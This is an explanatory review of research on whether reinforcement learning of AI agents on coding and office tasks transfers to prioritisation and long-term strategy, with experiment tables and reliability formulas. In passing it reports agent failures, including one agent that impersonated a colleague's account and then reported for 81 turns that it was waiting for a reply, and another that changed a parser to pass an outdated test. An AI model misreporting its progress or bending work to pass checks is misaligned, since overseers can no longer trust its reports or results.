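# Whether AI agents trained on specific tasks can also prioritise and plan over long periods

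## The question and the ideas needed to test it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, in repeated steps, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. AI companies train their agents largely on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a spreadsheet has the right total. Agents have become very good at these tasks. Most jobs also require prioritisation, which means deciding what to spend limited time, money or attention on first. They also require strategy, which is a plan that coordinates many decisions toward a distant goal and changes as evidence arrives. Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable tasks also teaches these skills, and the answer affects how much of a person's job an AI system could take over.

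### Two claims about the same training

The narrow view is that a company that trains a model for specific skills, such as programming or scheduling, gets a system that does those tasks well but prioritises and plans badly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for something close to it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this approach would be a dead end if models were close to learning the way people do. A year later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but can't be Patel's video editor. Patel still expects superintelligence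 by 2030, because AI research is itself full of checkable results, so the narrow view does not imply that progress will be slow.

The rival claim, the general view, is that practice on enough varied tasks builds a general ability to pursue goals, which the model then applies to tasks it never practised. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He cited the early language model GPT-1, which learned from a small body of literary text and coped poorly with other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet text and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as working out the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects training on tasks to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and many other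 areas. In his view, developers build so many practice environments to give models breadth rather than any particular skill. He was slightly less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars.

A company might buy these environments because it has to teach every skill separately, or because it wants varied training to make its models more general, so the environments themselves don't show which view is right. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei that models need checkable results to train on but then often work well outside their training, "albeit less well". The disagreement is about how much less well, and two terms help to make that measurable. A task family is a group of tasks that share a format, tools and a grading method, such as fixing bugs in a code repository. Transfer is an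 improvement, caused by training, on kinds of tasks that were absent from that training.

### How agents learn, and why strategy is hard to teach

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and so gains a great deal of knowledge, including what people have written about running companies and winning wars. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model tries tasks, a grader rewards the results, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that earned more reward.

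Coding suits this method very well. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes how developers take a code repository with a feature missing and give identical copies to a thousand agents working in parallel. Because every attempt starts from the same place, any difference in success comes from what the agents did. The essay adds that checkable results alone aren't enough. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, yet agents improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding. Dwarkesh Patel thinks one reason is that Amazon won't let a thousand bots practise the same checkout, so developers have to build a copy of the site first.

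Models have few examples of long projects to learn from. Nobody can build a copy of a market or an election, and it may take months or years to find out whether the founder of a new business chose well, by which time the market has changed. People learn to run long projects partly by running them, and a few are usually enough, but models need far more. It is also hard to assign credit for a result to particular decisions. If a shop ends the year in profit, the cause might be a price cut in March, a new supplier in June, or a fire at a competitor. RL typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, so the longer the attempt, the less the model can learn from that reward about any one decision. The newsletter Interconnects, in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, put the attempts of its day at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) per answer, and the problems that people hoped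 to train on next at one million to 100 million. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, lists exploration and credit assignment among the things that longer sequences of actions make harder.

For these reasons, companies can't easily train strategy directly, but agents might still pick it up from pretraining or from shorter tasks. Patel doubts that shorter tasks would teach it, and points to Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts (the text it can process at once) may degrade when it has to work with long ones. Patel asks how office tasks would prepare a model to build a company if short practice doesn't prepare it for long work. Patel admits to perhaps reading too much into the remark, which seems right, because losing track of a long text is a different failing from choosing the wrong goal.

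### Ngo's chief executive

The disagreement predates today's agents. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo published a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from first principles, which he later discussed in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). Ngo distinguished two routes to capable AI. On the task-based route, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. On the generalisation-based route, a system uses earlier experience of other things to understand new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo treated the two as ends of a spectrum, since how finely to divide up "tasks" is somewhat arbitrary.

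Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, perhaps for most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, but to struggle with a job like running a company. Chief executives set a direction, choose whom to hire and write speeches, and each of these tasks depends on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals and governments, and how all of them will change over decades. Simulating so much of the world for training seemed virtually impossible to Ngo, and there are far too few real chief executives to learn from, since RL often needs billions of training steps. Ngo instead proposed training agents on other tasks with plentiful data, even very different ones, so that their planning and learning skills would carry over. Humans are a precedent for this, because they evolved in an environment without companies, yet some run companies well after comparatively little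 further training.

Current training looks task-based, with one graded exercise after another, but its defenders hope for the result of the generalisation-based route. The human precedent makes that hope reasonable, but it can't show that coding exercises are a rich enough training environment. Ngo raised the possibility that some particular feature of the ancestral environment, such as social competition, was necessary, though he thought developers could probably recreate it.

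### Length, execution and strategy

Giving agents longer and longer tasks would show where they fail, but a single score on a long task does not separate the effects of the task's length, how reliably the agent carries out each step, and how good its choices are. A long-horizon task here means one that needs many decisions that depend on one another and whose results may show only much later. Execution means correctly carrying out a step or plan that is already settled.

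The length of a task is hard to define. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. In its example, buying headphones under a price limit takes eight actions, and the task is still short if an agent takes 50 and fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Another common measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take.

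Errors in execution alone can make an agent fail badly on long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The agent's chance of success is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Success rate per step (p) | Steps at which the chance of finishing falls to half | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
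|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 | 95% |

Three agents could follow the same excellent plan and get these three results. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the first agent can't plan and that the third can. The table also shows why small gains in reliability matter so much, since cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it manage tasks about ten times as long.

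Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this relation and then tested execution alone, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right every time, yet even the best of them, answering without any written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before they answered lasted far longer, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. Those models are old now, but the test design is still useful because it shows that agents can fail on long tasks even when they have no decisions to make.

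Real agents break the formula's assumptions, so they can do worse or better than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones, though the reasoning models didn't have this problem. Agents can also notice and repair an error, which pⁿ doesn't allow for. The evidence on how well they do this is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, cites a comparison in which the weakest of three models corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help and the strongest corrected 16.7%.

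The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed a constant failure rate as the natural starting assumption for agents, but he has since withdrawn it. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to results on tasks of different lengths. In that curve, a number k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. The value was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the one an agent completes half the time, the chance of success would be 0.1% with constant risk, about 6% with a k of 0.6, and about 20% with the human value. The curve can't establish that better strategy explains the human advantage. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the hard ones end runs early and the surviving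 runs are mostly on easy ones, so the average risk falls even if nobody plans any better.

Agents fail at long tasks because of poor planning as well as poor execution. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains, including web and database work, and found that planning errors and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, annotate 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, most often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 56 of the runs, it was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again if restarted from a checkpoint. Many of these "planning" faults are small, such as doing two sub-tasks in the wrong order, and are quite different from faults in a chief executive's strategy. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines something closer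 to strategy, using fully predictable environments where chance could not cause failures. Agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while agents that looked ahead before committing did much better.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for the general view would be transfer, meaning that a model trained on some task families does better on a family it has never practised than it did before the training. Outsiders seldom know everything a company trained on, so for most commercial models they can only guess which tasks are unpractised. Experiments in which researchers control the training therefore deserve extra weight. Even real transfer could be limited to execution. Training on code might make a model more careful at every step of everything it does, which would raise its p and its scores on unfamiliar long tasks,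 though its priorities could be as poor as before.

Separating the two requires tests that hold execution fixed while the choices vary. *LUMINA* (2026) does something close to this in artificial environments where a program can work out the best available actions. At each turn, the program supplies one skill perfectly, such as planning or keeping track of the situation, and the improvement shows how much the lack of that skill was limiting the agent. The help generally raised performance, though the amount depended on the model and the environment. Nobody can compute the best move for a real company, so tests of business judgement need a cruder method. They can reduce each action to a simple command that the software carries out reliably, so that the agent can get little wrong except its decisions, and then compare the agent with a rule-based baseline, a short program of fixed rules without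 a language model. If the agent issues every command correctly and still does worse than the baseline, the problem is its choices, which would support the narrow view. It would also support the narrow view if training raised scores on the practised family but didn't improve decisions elsewhere.

The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether it tests long-term prioritising and planning. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and quotes Ord's judgement that there is "very little evidence" that such systems can ask powerful questions. Finding the proof must have involved some prioritisation, since any solver has to decide which approaches to drop. But other people had chosen the problem and anyone could check the answer, whereas a chief executive has to choose which problems to work on and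 cannot check decisions so easily.

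## Training on coding alone and on office work alone

Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has run two experiments that directly test whether training on one kind of work improves a model's performance on others. In each, its researchers further trained a capable model that anyone can download and compared its scores on outside tests before and after. They trained one model only on coding and the other on office work. The office-work model got better at fixing software even though its training included no coding tasks.

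Surge has a commercial interest in these results. The researchers all work there, and the training tasks come from its own collections. On its sales page, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, Surge offers sets of coding and office tasks much like those in the experiments, advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks" and lets some customers pay only if the data improves the scores they care about. SiliconANGLE (2025) put Surge's annual revenue at more than $1 billion. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a single year, according to a press report cited by Epoch AI. Neither experiment compared Surge's tasks with an equal amount of other data, so the results don't show whether cheaper tasks would have worked as well.

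### 1,700 coding tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was already good at programming. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent received a real code repository and a request for a specific change. Tests hidden from the agent checked the new behaviour, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. In the other 700, the agent worked at a command line and had to produce a concrete output, which a hidden program checked against several criteria.

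The reward for an attempt was the share of the requested checks that passed, unless the agent had broken something:

R = g × (requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks)

Here g is 1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes, and 0 if any fails. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks and broke no existing tests earned 0.25. An attempt that satisfied all 12 but broke one of 100 existing tests earned 0.

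The model made eight attempts at each task, and the RL algorithm compared each reward with the average of the eight. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With an all-or-nothing reward and a chance q of success on each attempt, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 66% when q is 5%. Partial credit avoids many of these ties because one failed attempt can earn a higher reward than another, but it doesn't show which decisions within an attempt led to the reward.

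The model went through the training tasks about once. The researchers adjusted only a small set of extra weights attached to the model, gave it no worked examples to imitate, and decided in advance to test the final version instead of picking the best one. They also checked that no training task overlapped with the six outside tests. The scores below are the share of tasks the model solved in a single attempt.

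| Outside test | What it asks for | Before | After | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in existing repositories | 60.1% | 64.8% | 439, then 474 of 731 |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing repositories | 31.0% | 43.4% | 35, then 49 of 113 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% | 60, then 73 of 89 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1 of 74, then 8 of 66 |
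| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0, then 5 of 66 |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1, then 5 of 20 |

The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are published figures for the same model. The untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE when the researchers ran it, so using the higher published figure makes the gain look smaller. The six tests amount to five independent sets because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3. The pooled gain over those five sets was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0), so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

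*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matters most here because its tasks are longer than any in the training. It contains 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler, building a working copy of the chat program Slack, and translating the server-management system Kubernetes into another programming language. The researchers estimated that each project would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and they gave agents two to ten hours. They tested 13 combinations of a model and a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Each combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

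The rise from one solved project to five suggests that practice on shorter tasks can help with much longer ones, which Patel doubted. But these numbers are tiny, and there was only one run before training and one after. The 95% confidence interval for SWE-Marathon alone runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 42.3. The evidence that coding practice improved coding in general is much stronger than the evidence that it improved multi-hour builds.

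### What changed in the coding agent

When the untrained model failed a DeepSWE task, it had usually come close to passing. Of its 83 failed runs, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the runs broke nothing that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues describe a task with 20 requirements, including one that two statistics functions belong to a particular object. The untrained model wrote working functions but put them outside the object, so it passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. The trained model put them inside it and passed all 137.

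The pⁿ formula predicts near misses like this. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it would meet all of them 67% of the time. Greater care alone could therefore explain much of the gain.

The researchers also read pairs of runs, one from before training and one from after, on tasks that only the trained model solved. The untrained model tended to test the cases its code already handled, while the trained model based its tests on the specification. The untrained model also sometimes deleted things it should have kept, or checked its work against its own mistaken assumption. On a SWE-Marathon project to write a decompressor for the Zstandard file format, the agent had no existing copy of the program to compare against. The trained model wrote a compressor first, so it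 could make test files and check whether the decompressor restored them intact.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, and not domain knowledge, which the original model largely had. This is plausible, since the training tasks included no compressors and a single pass over 1,700 tasks gives a model little chance to learn new fields. Training also cut the median run on DeepSWE from 150 steps to 98, even though the trained model checked its work more carefully.

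But reading only newly solved tasks can't show how common the new habits were, or how often they failed to help. All six tests are also technical computer work, mostly programming. SWE-Bench Pro has the same format as the 1,000 repository tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the same format as the 700 command-line tasks, so some of these gains hardly count as transfer.

### 363 office tasks

The office experiment, from August 2026, crossed a wider gap between training and test tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which was much smaller and far weaker at coding. They trained it on 363 tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, documents, slides, calendars, web research and file management. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use. At the end of each run, a program checked the files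 and other results against a list of criteria.

The model almost never completed these tasks at first, so RL alone would have had few successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore first trained Qwen to imitate 3,000 of the best runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, on the training tasks. They then ran RL on the same tasks, with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. Attempts that met fewer than half the criteria had a minimum reward of up to 0.40, depending on whether they made tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally.

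| Test | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping simulated customers | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in existing repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
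| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Surge AI has revised some of these figures. Its online companion report labels the tables for the held-out and tool-use tests "corrected", and the paper describes most of its scores as an updated evaluation. The τ²-Bench result comes from the earlier version. That version also included scores from four attempts per task, which rose from 25.9% to 36.1% on Toolathlon and from 67.7% to 72.2% on BFCL-V4. The researchers no longer have the raw data to establish exactly what those four-attempt scores measured. The gains are similar in both sets, so the revision doesn't undermine the main finding, but the single-attempt figures in the table are the ones to use.

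SWE-Bench Pro provides the best evidence of transfer between kinds of work. The increase of 5.8 points is about 42 more tasks out of 731. If the two runs were independent samples, that would be roughly 2.6 standard errors, so luck on the test is unlikely to explain it. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks, which is weak evidence by itself. Mehta and colleagues trained the model this way only once, and another run might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

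The researchers also trained the model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time. Performance did not improve and eventually got worse. They suspect that the model was overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of those tasks. They suggest that more varied tasks would help more than further practice on the same ones, which fits Amodei's view that developers build many environments for breadth.

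### Why spreadsheets might help with software

Surge's researchers think that office work and coding both depend on goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track through a long task. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, divide this ability into four parts: choosing the right immediate target, understanding the situation accurately, keeping the larger requirements in mind, and checking that the work is really done. The companion report compares the model trained on office work to a junior engineer who gets better at reviewing code after a year of planning weddings.

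The paper gives similar examples of failure in office work and coding. In a course-scheduling task, every course had to be at second-year level. The untrained model noted the rule and ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later chose that course while repairing an overloaded semester. In a coding task, it wrote a parser that kept certain characters, as instructed, then changed the parser to pass an old test written for the previous behaviour. In both tasks, the untrained model broke a requirement it had followed earlier in order to fix a smaller problem. The trained model did not.

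To find such cases, the researchers took 103 tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. They had Claude trace where each failed run first went wrong, then checked its reports against the original runs. The counts don't quite fit the published scores. Ritchie and colleagues list 12 newly solved tasks from the held-out set, but 27.5% of 40 tasks is only 11. They also list 77 newly solved tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, where the net gain was about 42. If the count of 77 is roughly right, the trained model must also have failed about 35 coding tasks that it solved before training, and the comparison leaves those out.

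Statistics from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid this selection problem. The agent ran a standard test program in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. It looked things up about as often as before, but the share of what it looked up that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its code changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Smaller changes aren't always better, but together these figures suggest that the agent worked more carefully, in a field that its training tasks never covered.

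### Other explanations for the gains

A shared tool format could explain some of the improvement. In the coding experiment, four of the six tests used a simple command-line harness like the one in training. The other two used harnesses new to the model, and its scores on them still rose, by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 20 points on SWE-Marathon. Familiarity with one harness therefore can't explain all of the improvement, although the SWE-Marathon result is too uncertain to add much support. Format does seem to matter somewhat, since *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that training agents under several harnesses improved their results.

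The training in the office experiment overlapped considerably with Toolathlon. Mehta and colleagues modelled their training collection partly on that test and reused some of its tools and tool descriptions. They also considered Toolathlon scores when choosing which model to train and which to imitate. The training included no Toolathlon tasks, but the 9.6-point gain could come partly from the model's familiarity with the tools.

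SWE-Bench Pro had much less in common with the office tasks, so a shared format is a weaker explanation there. But the model may still have practised with a programmer's tools despite having no coding tasks in its training. The paper's list of training categories includes terminals and bash, the command language that coding agents use to search repositories and run tests. Before the researchers intervened, the model would also sometimes repeat a malformed tool call until it ran out of room in its context. Training that fixed such faults would raise scores on any task with tools, but it would not so easily explain why the agent ran tests in twice as many of its coding attempts.

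The result is also harder to interpret because Qwen may have copied its careful habits from Kimi K2.6's 3,000 example runs, and the later practice on office tasks may have added little. Kimi is itself a capable coding agent, which Desai and colleagues tested on SWE-Marathon. The habits would still have transferred from office work to code, but they might have originated in whatever training made Kimi careful. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of imitation and practice. The researchers also didn't repeat it without the minimum reward for effort, which could have taught Qwen simply to keep trying and to hand something in. Ritchie and colleagues accept that greater persistence or better use of tools may account for part of the gain.

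RL may also make a model more reliable at things it can already do. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes a stage of RL on competitive programming problems. That stage raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 68.6% to 75.9%. But the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%, so most of the benefit came from problems the model could already solve sometimes. The near misses in Surge's coding experiment fit the same pattern.

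There is less evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from code to other work. Surge did not test its coding-trained model on office tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that RL on code and web search alone brought no improvement on three tests of general tool use, including τ²-Bench, while RL on a broad set of artificial tasks brought substantial gains. The models and methods differ too much from Surge's for a strict comparison, but both sets of results are consistent with the idea that varied practice transfers well and practice on code alone transfers poorly. If so, training on code alone may not teach agents to run a business.

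### How much prioritising the tests required

Most of the outside tests required very little prioritisation under uncertainty. BFCL-V4 mainly tests whether a model calls the right function correctly. In SWE-Bench Pro, somebody has already decided which problem is worth fixing, and the agent has to find the relevant code, change it and check the result. τ²-Bench adds some uncertainty, because the agent must find out what a customer needs, but the agent has few competing demands on its time.

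Long office tasks can involve less management than they seem to. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. In their breakdown of the task, the agent looks up the budget target, usage thresholds and notice periods, then applies them. Finding the company's priorities and keeping track of them is hard, but the agent doesn't have to decide what they should be.

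SWE-Marathon comes closest to requiring real prioritisation. Most of its projects have a detailed specification and a large set of tests that the agent must satisfy in full, so persistence and checking matter most. A few are more open, such as training a small language model to a set standard within a size limit, or making a program run in fewer than 1,250 cycles on an unusual processor. In these, the agent must choose which ideas to try without knowing which will work, and give up on the bad ones soon enough to try others. The newly solved project that Mehta and colleagues describe, the Zstandard decompressor, is not one of these open projects, because the file format has a published definition.

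Even in the open projects, agents had a handicap, because Desai and colleagues didn't tell them how much time they had. The researchers acknowledge that this may affect prioritisation and pacing, since a sensible plan for two hours differs from one for ten. They also analysed 526 failed runs from half of the projects. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. All but two of the 526 showed signs of inadequate checking. Some of the timeouts may reflect poor choices about where to spend effort, but others came from agents repeating the same commands, which is a failure of execution.

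The coding reward gave the agent little practice in setting priorities either. Every requested check counted equally, so the agent never had to work out which requirement mattered most to the user. The researchers set the one firm priority, which was to protect what already worked.

The trained models made some better choices about how to use their effort. The coding model needed fewer steps, and the office model spent less time rereading. Holding on to a requirement through a long repair is also part of carrying out a strategy. But a strategy has to change when evidence shows it isn't working. For example, a shop owner who learns that customers don't want a product should stop stocking it, even if the plan called for a full shelf. Both experiments rewarded agents for meeting a fixed list of requirements.

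## Controlled experiments with new environments and longer tasks

Surge's experiments changed many things about a model at once, so it's hard to tell which part of the training helped. Other researchers have used smaller models in simple simulated worlds, where it's practical to train many copies and change one thing at a time. Some moved a trained agent into a new environment, while others kept the environment the same and made the tasks longer. Agents usually kept little of their improvement in new environments, and whether they coped with longer tasks depended on what made the tasks longer.

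### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five text-based environments: a simulated online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

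| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
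| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the larger model's score by 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and by 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. The 3.4-point average slightly overstates how well the training transferred, because about three fifths of it came from tests in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Across the other four test environments, the average gain was 1.7 points, and scores on SearchQA and ALFWorld fell slightly.

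The largest gain outside the training environment was 18.5 points, on WebShop after training on SearchQA. The untrained agent tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar. Training on SearchQA had taught the agent to search for the key details and pick the relevant facts out of long results, which is just as useful for shopping. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions and performed poorly without it.

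Transfer was much stronger within a single environment. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Training in several environments also helped, though the narrow view would predict part of this benefit. A model trained in all five environments, one after another, did about as well in each as a model trained on a mixture of them, but it was tested only in environments it had already practised in. Agents that trained in two environments and were tested in the other three provide better evidence that training carries over to new environments. Training in WebShop and then in a second environment raised TextCraft scores by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 points for WebShop alone. But agents that trained in TextCraft and then in WebShop, SearchQA or BabyAI got worse at ALFWorld.

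### Which environments cost the least elsewhere

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that RL in one environment lowered success in others, whereas Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. The study used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it to imitate example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They then ran RL in one environment, tested the agent in the other three, and repeated each experiment three times. RL raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points and lowered it in all 12 tests in other environments.

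Some of that loss is probably forgetting. The model had learned three of the environments from examples shortly before, and RL in one of them may have overwritten what it knew about the others. A second set of runs began from a model that had practised only briefly in WebShop. After RL in ALFWorld or Sokoban, its success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to about 15%. Its success in Sokoban, where it had no earlier practice to forget, hardly changed after RL in the other environments.

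Liu and colleagues wanted to know which training environments did the least harm. They roughly estimated how much information the agent had to sort through from the amount of text it had to read at each step. They roughly estimated how hard the planning was from the number of steps an attempt took, counting every failure as 50 steps. The average losses below are calculated from their success rates.

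| Trained on | Gain in that environment (points) | Average loss in the other three (points) | Characters per step | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two environments that combined plenty of text with long attempts did the least damage. Realism didn't seem to matter. Agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did better in the science laboratory than agents trained on ALFWorld's household chores, which resemble laboratory work much more closely.

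Four environments are too few to settle what matters, and the table suggests a simpler explanation: agents lost more when they had specialised more. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere rose from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. So specialisation seems to increase losses elsewhere, but it doesn't explain the whole difference.

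The researchers then changed the amount of text directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. Total success in the unseen environments rose by between 6% and 33%, when recalculated from the individual success rates (the paper's summary reports up to 42.5%). This is good evidence that learning to ignore distractions makes an agent more robust. However, the added details mostly just reduced the harm done by RL. The agent did better in an unseen environment than before RL in only one of 15 comparisons.

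In most cases, written reasoning also helped agents perform in environments they hadn't trained in. In one pair of runs, two agents trained in ALFWorld, and only one reasoned before acting. The agent that didn't reason scored higher in ALFWorld, at 77.0% against 73.0%, but scored only 0.8% in WebShop, against 15.2% for the agent that did. A model can apparently learn one environment very well through habits that don't work elsewhere, and this can't be detected from its scores in that environment.

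### When only the length changes

In a 2025 execution test, Sinha and colleagues gave models the whole plan, but the models still broke down on long tasks. Later studies examined how task length affects training. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in the number of actions required. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. Most of the work used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*. As the puzzles got longer, training became unstable and performance could collapse, although no single decision became harder.

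Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning longer puzzles to exploration and credit assignment. A model that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time would finish about a third of puzzles with 10 empty cells and fewer than 1% of those with 45, so it would have almost no successes to learn from on the longer puzzles. When it fails on the last cell, the training signal also penalises all the correct moves before it.

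*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) measures the second problem in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained in ALFWorld with a standard RL method. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of training attempts were partial successes, but they received the same zero reward as complete failures. Rewarding milestones raised the success rate, and the relative improvement grew with task length, from 26.2% to 73.6%.

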